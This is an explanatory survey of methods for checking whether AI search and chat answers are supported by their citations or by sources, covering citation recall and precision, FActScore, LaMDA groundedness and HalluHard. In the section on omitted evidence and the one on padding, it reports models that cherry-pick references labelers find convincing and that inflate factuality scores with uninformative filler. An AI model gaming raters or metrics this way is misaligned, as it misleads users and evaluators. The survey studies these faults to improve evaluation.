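GopherCite attaches one quotation to one short answer. Commercial search chatbots write several sentences and may cite several pages for each, so an answer can contain unsupported sentences and irrelevant citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measure these faults separately in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*.

**Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Each sentence counts as one statement, and raters apply the AIS test to all the pages cited for that sentence, taken together.

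**Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation counts if its page supports the whole statement. It also counts if its page supports part of the statement, provided the cited pages together support all of it and no single page does so alone. This second rule avoids penalising a system for combining information from several pages.

Take an invented answer about cycling, with four sentences and five citations:

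| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling strengthens the heart and lowers cholesterol. | A covers only the heart, B only cholesterol | yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| It also builds leg muscle. | C confirms this, D is about repairing bicycles | yes, by C | 1 of 2 |
| Most doctors recommend it. | none | no | none to count |
| It halves the risk of diabetes. | E reports a lower risk but gives no figure | no | 0 of 1 |

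Recall is 2/4 = 50%, and precision is 3/5 = 60%. Page E supports part of its sentence, as A and B do, but nothing else supplies the missing figure.

Either measure can mislead on its own. A system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. One that wrote twenty sentences and gave a single accurate citation would have 100% precision and 5% recall. Liu and colleagues therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is about 55% in the cycling example.

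Recall depends heavily on which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues leave out questions, commands and remarks that the system makes about itself. They include every statement about the outside world, even "The sky is blue", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. An uncited obvious truth therefore lowers recall as much as an uncited falsehood.

### An audit of four search engines in 2023

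Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent each system 1,450 queries in late February and March 2023. The queries included past Google searches, new questions from Reddit, debate topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

The 34 annotators were crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. They first rated how fluent and useful an answer was, on five-point scales, without seeing its citations. They then removed any sentences that did not need a citation. Finally, they read the cited pages, judged whether each one gave full, partial or no support, and copied the sentences they had based their judgment on. Annotating an answer with citations took about four minutes.

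| System | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

On average, about half of the sentences had full support, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. YouChat left most of its statements without support, which lowered average recall considerably; the other three systems averaged 65%. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, so the systems were not scored on exactly the same set of queries.

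Recall was lower on open-ended questions, averaging 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions compared with 63.4% on Google queries with a short factual answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a search finds no page that answers the question directly, the systems write unsupported sentences instead.

One annotator judged each answer, except for a sample of 250 that three annotators judged. In that sample, raw agreement between pairs of annotators was 82.0% on whether a citation supported its statement.

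The scores describe products from early 2023. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) audited ten newer models from five providers and found that 30.6% of about 761,000 citations misrepresented their source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. An LLM judge that had been checked against human annotators labeled the citations on a five-level scale. The two audits also used different queries, so comparing their averages cannot show whether citations have become more or less accurate.

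Some bad citations arise because the model never opened the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave seven model configurations identical search results, and they answered from the search-result snippets alone, without opening any page, between 2.6% and 76.0% of the time. Citations were unfaithful in 6.4% of these cases, compared with 2.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Checking citations can also expose outdated answers. On one set of open questions, 27 of 33 citations in outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 in current answers.

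### Accurate citations and perceived usefulness

In the 2023 audit, the systems with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, which can be reproduced from the four pairs of averages in the table. With only four systems, whose usefulness ratings differ by at most 0.28 points, this is weak evidence of a general rule. It also does not show that, within one system, better-cited answers seem less useful.

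Liu and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation, that some systems copied more than others. A copied sentence is almost always supported by its source page, but it may not answer the question. For an essay question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased pages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was largely irrelevant. Across the four systems, precision tended to be higher when statements were more similar to their sources (a correlation of 0.80).

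Annotators in this audit rated usefulness before they saw any citations. Ordinary users see the citations and may give credit for ones they haven't checked. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two chatbots' answers to their own questions. For some 800 conversations, an LLM checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations were associated with winning votes (coefficient 0.285), and irrelevant ones were associated almost as strongly (0.273), which suggests that many users could not tell them apart or did not look. The analysis is correlational, so the irrelevant citations may not have caused the wins.

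Other users seem to be more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, supporting citations were associated with more votes and irrelevant ones with fewer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred varied sources but fewer citations. The judges also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

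### CiteEval: judging citations against the other passages

Citation recall and precision depend only on the pages the system cited. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores therefore overrate some citations and underrate others. Suppose an answer explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film. If the script states the principle correctly, the citation gets full marks, even if the search also returned a physics textbook. A citation that supports only half of a sentence may get no credit, even if it was the best one available.

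In their protocol, annotators see the question, the complete answer and up to ten passages the search returned, including those the model did not cite. They check each sentence of the answer in three steps.

1. **Context.** The annotator decides where the content of the sentence comes from: the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge. Only sentences that draw on the passages go on to the next steps. A sentence that merely repeats the question does not need a citation, so it does not lower the score.
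2. **Editing.** The annotator corrects the citations and gives a reason for each change. The reasons for deleting a citation are that it is misleading, redundant or worse than another available source. The reasons for adding one are that it supplies missing evidence, replaces a weaker source or adds credibility.
3. **Rating.** The annotator rates the original citations from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent), using the edits as a guide.

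Three annotators independently labelled each of 1,200 answers from four language models. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.980 for the context and 0.774 for the rating. The rating figure is more informative, because 87% of sentences drew on the retrieved passages, which made the context usually easy to label. The AIS raters reached similar agreement on a yes/no question, so the extra detail of a five-point scale did not obviously reduce reliability.

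Annotators gave 62.0% of the rated sentences a 5 and 10.3% a 1. Of all edit labels, 67.8% were for citations the annotators left unchanged. The most common reason for a change was missing evidence, at 11.3% of the labels, and 6.7% were for sources added for credibility. Annotators rarely replaced a weak source with a better one, so cases like the film script were uncommon in this material.

Xu and colleagues also compared automatic checkers with the human ratings. Their own checker reached a correlation of 0.731 on individual sentences, and an older checker based on the AIS definition reached 0.409. This difference exaggerates the benefit of the wider context because the older checker runs on a much weaker model. A different support-based method using GPT-4o reached 0.607. The new checker also received the same rating guidelines as the annotators, which would tend to bring its scores closer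 to theirs.

### Evidence that the model leaves out

CiteEval annotators can notice that the model overlooked a better supporting passage, but they can't see passages the search missed, and none of the six reasons for an edit covers a passage that contradicts the answer. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, annotators could report that the cited pages contradicted a statement or one another, but they looked only at those pages.

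The main weakness of checking the citations an answer supplies is that the check doesn't cover evidence the answer leaves out. Menick and colleagues give the example of a model that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate its results. The quotation is genuine and supports the claim, so a rater who follows the instructions will pass it. An answer can therefore have perfect citation recall and precision while omitting most of the evidence.

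Training on such ratings can make the problem worse. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and returned the one ranked highest by a reward model, a second model trained to predict labelers' preferences. An answer with one-sided but persuasive references could therefore be ranked highest. GopherCite's reward model received the quotation without the rest of the page, to match what the raters saw, so it could not penalise a quotation for what it left out.

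Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. For each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, they wrote a sceptical question, a neutral one and an affirming one, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The affirming questions seemed to get inaccurate answers more often than the others, but the researchers considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion. They found no clear evidence that the wording changed how often WebGPT endorsed the false belief, and WebGPT rejected such beliefs in its answers more often than it affirmed them. The test did not record which pages the model had seen and passed over, so it provides little direct evidence about cherry-picking.

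Later studies come closer to measuring omission:

- In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts marked which of the retrieved passages were relevant to each medical question. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages and Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%. Some of the uncited passages may only have repeated what the cited ones said.
- *DeepTRACE* (2025) put debate questions to search tools that write long research reports. The share of one-sided answers was 54.7% for GPT-5's research mode and 94.8% for Copilot's.
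- *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had language models rewrite the sentences in which scientific papers cite other work. In the human versions, 19% of citations contrasted with the work they cited. The models wrote fewer of these, and turned roughly half of the genuinely critical ones into supportive ones.

The last finding, the loss of disagreement, is probably the most troubling for citation checks, because a supportive sentence can cite a real paper accurately and still omit the objection that a human author would have raised.

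Both the WebGPT and GopherCite teams suggest debate as a remedy. One model would look for evidence for a claim, another for evidence against it, and the rater would see both. In the replication example, the second model could quote the failed replications. Debate could also help with claims that no short quotation can establish. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. The rater could accept this claim if the opposing model could not find a counterexample.

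Neither team tested debate in these papers. Debate would work only if the opposing model searched well, since a rater could mistake a poor search for a lack of contrary evidence. When both sides produce genuine quotations, the rater also has to decide which source to believe, a judgment the "Supported" label was meant to make unnecessary.

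## Checking atomic facts against Wikipedia

When raters check every answer against the same knowledge base, the system being tested can't choose the evidence. In FActScore, one of the most widely used protocols of this kind, raters check short biographies against English Wikipedia, one fact at a time. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed the protocol for long texts that mix true and false statements. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information.

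### From a biography to labelled facts

The human version of the protocol has four steps:

1. **Sample people.** The researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across 20 categories that combined five levels of fame with four world regions.
2. **Generate biographies.** Each system received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Software removed replies in which the system declined to answer.
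3. **Split the text.** OpenAI's InstructGPT drafted a list of atomic facts for each sentence, and human annotators corrected it. They split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
4. **Label the facts.** Other annotators searched English Wikipedia and marked each fact as Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant.

One generated sentence said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows, and it was split into eight atomic facts. Wikipedia confirmed her appearance in the first show but not in the other two, so raters marked those two appearances as Not-supported. They marked the statements that these two are TV shows as Irrelevant, because whether something is a TV show matters to her biography only if she appeared in it. The Irrelevant label also covers material about another person or topic.

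Raters could search all of Wikipedia but could not use other sources or their own knowledge. If Wikipedia did not contain a fact, they had to choose Not-supported, so this label covers both contradicted and missing information. They also had to mark half-truths Not-supported. For example, "Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced" gets this label because the couple later remarried, unless a later sentence in the biography mentions the remarriage.

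### The formula and its assumptions

For a biography y, let A_y be its list of atomic facts and C the knowledge base. The score of the biography is the share of its facts that C supports:

f(y) = (number of facts in A_y that C supports) / |A_y|

FActScore measures the percentage of atomic facts in a biography that Wikipedia supports. A biography with 7 of its 10 facts supported scores 70%, but it would score zero under the all-or-nothing rule in Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system's FActScore is the average of these percentages over the prompts it answers.

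FActScore averages the scores of individual biographies, giving each equal weight regardless of length. If Wikipedia supports 7 of the 10 facts in one biography (70%) and 10 of the 40 in another (25%), the system's FActScore is 47.5%, although Wikipedia supports only 34% of the facts overall (17 of 50).

The definition rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the knowledge base supports a fact.
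- All facts are equally important, so a wrong birthplace costs no more than a wrong detail about a minor film.
- The statements in the knowledge base do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy these assumptions reasonably well. They treat truth as relative to a source that readers trust, and warn against using the method for debatable claims or for sources that often disagree.

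### The human results from 2023

The raters were freelancers who listed fact-checking as a skill and had passed a two-hour test. They assessed InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search chatbot PerplexityAI.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered (%) | 99.5 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore (%) | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
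| Score without Irrelevant facts (%) | about 49 | about 65 | about 85 |
| Raw agreement between raters (%) | 96 | 90 | 88 |

The fourth row is calculated from the published share of each label. The formula has no rule for Irrelevant facts, but the published scores match these shares only if those facts stay in the denominator. Including them lowers PerplexityAI's score by about 14 points. It often copied search results that had little to do with the person, a fault that a reader might reasonably want to separate from making things up.

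ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known, and PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could look people up. All three systems also made more errors later in a biography, probably because they began with well-documented details such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes led to further ones.

Citations were no guide to accuracy. PerplexityAI attached them to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

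The agreement figures come from the tenth of the data that two people labelled, and Min and colleagues do not correct them for chance. If that tenth had the same mix of labels as the whole, kappa would be about 0.93 for InstructGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. The researchers attributed about 70% of the disagreements to debatable facts and another 21% to mistakes. One debatable fact was whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", since he had produced a single music video. The first assumption can therefore fail even in biographies, though only on the minority of facts that raters disputed.

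Labelling cost $4 per biography. At the hourly rate of $15 to $25, that pays for 10 to 16 minutes, or less than half a minute per fact on average. Technical material takes far longer. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts checking conclusions took about six minutes per fact, partly because they had to read full systematic reviews. They still agreed on only 69% of the labels for whether a review supported a fact.

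### Absence from Wikipedia counts as an error

A true fact that Wikipedia leaves out gets the same Not-supported label as an invented one. To estimate how often this happened, Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's Not-supported facts about little-known people. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. If a tenth of all ChatGPT's Not-supported facts were true, counting them as supported would raise its score by about three points.

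In a separate review, they sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's Not-supported facts by cause:

| Cause | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the fact | 13 | The biography has Glover Teixeira becoming a US citizen in 2023, and Wikipedia gives 2020 |
| The fact conflicts with the page as a whole, often because the page does not mention it | 7 | Julia Faye's page does not mention the film *Cleopatra*, and the film's page does not mention her |
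| The statement is subjective | 5 | An actor's achievements will prove "heroic" |
| The rater made a mistake | 3 | Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's page confirms |
| The statement is irrelevant | 1 | Little information is available about the person |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | Sajid Nadiadwala won several awards for the film *Kick* |

Fewer than half of these labels rest on a direct contradiction. In the last case, PerplexityAI had repeated a sentence from Wikipedia, but a table on Wikipedia listed only one award, and the researchers concluded that the sentence was wrong. The rater's label was right about the awards even though Wikipedia contained the claim, which makes this case a small exception to the third assumption.

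The raters' mistakes typically involved information that was on Wikipedia but not on the person's own page. The automatic version of FActScore retrieves passages only from that page, so it would probably repeat the mistake about Arbore every time.

The choice of evidence can affect scores much more than the first review suggests. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) automatically checked the same biography claims against web search results and against the person's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with the article, and the ranking of the models changed. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results supported. The gap is probably smaller for human raters, who can move between Wikipedia pages.

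One fix is to publish separate scores for different sets of evidence. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports a score based on a single Wikipedia page, another that adds search results, and a third that adds linked pages. Another fix is to label contradicted and missing information separately, as the experts in the health study did.

### Deciding what counts as one fact

People disagree about how much a single atomic fact should contain. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) gives the example "The dog was brown and very tall", which could be one fact or two. In the study, two people independently split three German administrative documents into atomic facts, and seven language models split 800 such documents under the same guidelines, which the team had revised several times. Agreement varied widely between the two people, among the models, and between people and models.

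Annotators disagreed most about how finely to split sentences containing "and" or "if", and about whether to repeat context in every fact. Short facts often depend on a condition or name stated elsewhere, and facts that include this context tend to be long. Three documents are very few for measuring human agreement, and official rules full of conditions are probably harder to split than biographies.

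Other studies found more agreement. Annotators of health videos in *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) agreed on 92% of their atomic splits. In *VISTA* (2025), the claims annotators identified in conversations overlapped with an average F1 of 0.86. As with *TROVE*, that figure may be too high, because the annotators edited claims that software had already extracted.

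Splitting a text into facts differently does not always change its score much. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split the same 6,000 biographies in several ways and scored the results automatically. When language models did the splitting, the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20 to 44, depending on the instructions and examples, but the average FActScore ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%. A method based on grammatical analysis gave a much lower score of 24.1%, but it produced nonsense such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Scores for individual systems varied more than the average, with GPT-4 scoring between 51.1% and 56.1% with the language-model splitters.

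Some splits count one error several times. The worked examples that Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT include a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, which yields three overlapping facts:

- He was the Command Module Pilot.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.

A wrong year in a biography would make only the last fact false, but a wrong role would make all three false. Human raters were told to judge what each fact adds to the previous one, so they should record one error in either case. The automatic checker receives each fact alone, without that instruction.

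Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any extracted fact that the original sentence does not support. With FActScore's own splitting method, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%, which suggests that some apparent errors came from the splitting rather than the biographies. They also rank splitting methods by how many facts per biography the original sentences support, which favors finer splitting but sets no clear limit on it. Schmidt and colleagues propose a visual tool that would show annotators where their splits differ so they can revise the guidelines.

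*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting a claim and checking its parts separately took two to four times as much computing, with almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped automatic checkers only when each part came with its own matching evidence. Both studies concern a single verdict on a whole claim, so they don't undermine FActScore's main reason for splitting, which is to give partial credit to a long text.

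### True facts that make a false biography

Checking facts separately can miss that a biography combines the lives of different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages for two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model gave both dates to one man. The biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it, although the man it describes never existed. Errors like this are why AIS raters judge whole outputs.

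Chiang and Lee propose a corrected measure, D-FActScore. Annotators group the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, match each group to one Wikipedia page, and check every fact in the group against that page only. For Hanley, they would have to choose the swimmer or the football figure, and would mark the facts about the other man as unsupported.

The researchers collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, gave language models passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. Three annotators labelled 100 results from each of three models:

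| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | People the text appears to describe | People whose facts it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Llama tended to copy sentences about different people into one life story, so it scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore.

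These names were chosen to cause confusion, so the results do not show how often models merge people in ordinary use. D-FActScore corrects only for mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. FActScore and D-FActScore would both accept the two facts without checking whether one explains the other.

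### Omissions, refusals and padding

FActScore measures precision, the share of a text's stated facts that Wikipedia supports, but not recall, how much of the important information the text includes. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she regained her place in the succession.

Refusing difficult prompts can also raise the score, because refusals are not counted. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If each refusal scored zero, ChatGPT would have 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, narrowing the gap from 16 points to 8. But this would penalize a system for declining to answer when it lacks the information, which is usually better than inventing a biography. Min and colleagues instead recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per answer alongside the score.

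A model can also pad its answer with obvious truths. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Mistral-7B to write uninformative or repetitive biographies. Its automatic FActScore rose from 54.0% for normal biographies to 83.0% for uninformative ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with uninformative text.

Their fix, CORE, filters the facts before anyone checks them. It removes facts that another fact already implies and gives little or no weight to statements that would be true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists. With this filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, its uninformative ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's uninformative text fell below 1%. The filter uses other language models to detect which facts imply others, so those models' errors affect the score.

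The most common way to adjust for short answers is F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines precision as the share of a text's facts that are supported, and recall as the number of supported facts divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. K is the number of supported facts needed for full recall. With K = 20, an answer whose only fact is supported has 100% precision, 5% recall and an F1@K of about 10%. An answer with 14 supported facts out of 20 scores 70% on all three.

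One of the training methods Amatya and colleagues tested produced biographies only one short sentence long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. It had the highest precision of any method, at 37.4%, but its recall was 1.9%, compared with 47.2% for the untrained model.

The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. Amatya and colleagues based it on the median number of claims in a pool of model answers, and changing the pool shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. The measure also counts the true facts in an answer regardless of which facts they are. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) uses F1@K for questions about government services, partly to stop models from repeating one correct fact. But under the definition above, each repetition still counts unless someone removes duplicates first.

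Measuring omissions properly requires a list of what a good answer should contain. In the health study, experts also checked whether generated conclusions covered a set of expected facts, and they agreed on 83% of those labels. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that such a list is too simple because it cannot represent how an answer should order or group its points. The paper also describes newer methods that drop FActScore's second assumption by giving important facts more weight.

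### Automatic versions and current use

At $4 per biography, human labelling was too expensive for routine testing, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a search tool retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model labels each fact as true or false. The best variant for each system came within two points of the human score, but no single variant was best for all three systems. Some variants overestimated scores by up to 17 points.

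An estimated total can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. One variant estimated ChatGPT's score to within 0.4 points, but its F1 for identifying individual unsupported facts was only 70.5%.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the InstructGPT model that split text into atomic facts. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced both that model and the fact-checking model with openly available ones, which they chose using the 2023 human labels. When Google's Gemma checked the facts, its scores differed from the human scores by 1.7 to 6.3 points, while those of Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, differed by up to 24.6. Olmo was good at splitting, however, so the recommended version uses Olmo to split and Gemma to check.

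On ten older language models, OpenFActScore's scores correlated above 0.99 with those from the 2023 automatic versions but were consistently lower. GPT-4 scored 73.1% and 59.9% with the two 2023 versions and 50.1% with OpenFActScore. FActScores are therefore comparable only if they were produced with the same splitter, checker and evidence.

Researchers still used the method in 2026, usually with a language model as the judge. *It's All Training* (2026) tested models on 500 subjects and reported both the score and the average number of facts per answer. It treated each subject as one unit when calculating confidence intervals, because facts about the same subject tend to be right or wrong together, and counting them as independent would make the results look too precise. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* applied a modified version to GPT-5 and other models and found that checking remained difficult,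 especially in languages other than English. *MedScore* (2025) adapted the step that splits text into facts for use on medical answers.

People now mostly audit these checkers instead of labelling every fact. Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore, a successor that extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them, with a kappa of 0.50. Both thought 24 were not claims at all. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its scores probably make models look less accurate than they are.

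## Searching the web to verify claims

Raters who are given no source or citations must find evidence themselves. The open web contains more true facts than Wikipedia, but two raters may read different pages, and their labels depend on what each one searched for, which pages they opened and which they trusted.

### LaMDA's groundedness score

Google researchers used a protocol of this kind to evaluate the chatbot LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, define groundedness as a share of the replies that make claims about the outside world:

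groundedness = (replies whose claims authoritative external sources can support) / (replies that make claims about the outside world)

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, 60 of them make such claims, and raters can verify 45 of those 60. Groundedness is 45/60, or 75%. Informativeness, a companion measure, divides the same 45 by all 100 replies. A reply such as "That's a great idea" therefore lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness.

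Raters answer three questions about each reply:

1. **Is the conversation understandable?** Raters who answer "no" say whether it is nonsensical or in a language other than English.
2. **Does the reply contain any factual claims?** One claim is enough, and raters who are unsure answer "yes". Claims about the speaker, the user or a person the public would not recognise do not count, because nobody could check them.
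3. **Is the reply factually correct?** Raters check every claim with a search tool. They answer "no" if anything departs from the general consensus in the search results, or if a link does not open. They answer "not sure" if they cannot verify a claim objectively or if the matter is controversial.

Three crowdworkers rated each of 784 replies, and the majority decided the label. Of LaMDA's replies that made claims, 73.2% counted as grounded. The other 26.8% were not necessarily false, because by definition replies that left most raters "not sure" also stay in the denominator and lower the score as much as errors do.

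Under the scoring instructions, raters do not have to record which pages they used, so it is hard to retrace how they reached a label. But in a separate task that produced training data, crowdworkers wrote down the queries they would use to investigate a claim, rewrote LaMDA's reply to fit what they found, and added the URLs of any web pages they had used.

In the same task, crowdworkers said whether they already knew a claim to be true. If three of them did, the researchers treated it as common knowledge that LaMDA could state without looking it up. This avoids a lot of unnecessary searching, but a misconception that all three workers shared would also count as common knowledge.

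### Correcting answers with Google or GPT-4o

Raters can also correct an answer instead of labelling it. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of model answers that appeared to contain errors. Forty participants each corrected 15 answers. Half of the participants checked facts with Google and half with GPT-4o, which searched the web and listed its references. Two Google users and two GPT-4o users corrected each answer, producing 600 corrected versions.

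The researchers told participants to fix false information, keep the original structure and style, and not paste text from either tool. A word processor recorded every change, and the researchers counted deleted text as confabulated. Participants took about an hour, or four minutes per answer.

The researchers expected people using GPT-4o to work faster and find more errors than people using Google, but found no significant difference. Google users took 61.8 minutes on average and deleted 3,667 tokens (characters or short pieces of text), while GPT-4o users took 61.1 minutes and deleted 3,442. With only 20 people per tool and large differences between individuals, the experiment could easily have missed a 20% difference in deletions.

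The number of deletions differed more by academic background. The 25 participants who had studied computing deleted 3,246 tokens on average, compared with 4,068 for the other 15. Most of the others came from the humanities, and many questions were about history or art, so they may have recognised more of the errors. But the two groups did not all correct the same answers, which could explain part of the gap.

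The researchers classed 59 questions as open-ended, such as one about the history of America, and 91 as closed, such as one asking for a list of countries. Participants inserted significantly more text into answers to open-ended questions but did not delete significantly more. Their agreement on what to delete was similar for both types of question.

Mu-SHROOM's original annotators had highlighted errors in the same answers, with only Wikipedia to consult. At least half of the annotators marked the same 195 tokens per answer with highlighting, compared with 269 with rewriting. Raw agreement on individual tokens was 0.46 with highlighting and 0.76 with rewriting. The researchers credit rewriting with keeping people focused, but better search tools could also have helped.

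Deletions are also an imperfect measure of error. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant changed the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. The deleted sentence was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* but did not belong in the corrected answer.

### Snippets and full pages

A rater can judge a claim from snippets, the short extracts on a search results page, or open the pages themselves. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), an automatic checker, runs five Google searches for each atomic fact and reads only the snippets.

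*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE with FActScore's automatic version and with the paper's own checker, BAFE. Three students with full internet access labelled 786 facts from 18 generated biographies, and the checkers were judged against the majority label.

| Checker | Evidence it reads | Agreement with people (%) | Minutes per biography |
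|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Snippets from five searches | 84.5 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then titles and snippets from one search if the page does not support the fact | 89.3 | 7.2 |

SAFE rejected the true claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. The search snippets it retrieved gave his date of birth and some film titles, while his Wikipedia article describes his stage work over several paragraphs. Some snippets also included Google's note that the words "career" and "plays" were missing from the result, which may have counted against the claim.

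BAFE's advantage doesn't come only from reading more. SAFE also rejected the claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, because its searches kept returning a line about "75 wins & 50 nominations" across all awards. BAFE correctly accepted the claim after a single search, because one of the snippets gave the right number. BAFE never opens the pages in its search results, so the comparison shows the value of adding one full article to snippets but doesn't test reading the top results in full.

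### HalluHard: required citations and full-text search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Another language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, so the model being tested gives three answers. It must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge then finds and reads those sources.

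Except in programming, where it assesses whole answers, the judge works claim by claim:

1. It extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. It searches the web up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence.
3. It opens a few of the results, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether that work supports the claim. A failure on either point makes the claim a hallucination.

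Checking separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim exposes real sources cited for things they do not contain. One model generated the claim that the benchmark SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

Giving models web search reduced both faulty references and unsupported content, but the latter remained common. On research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. That model dates from late 2025. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%.

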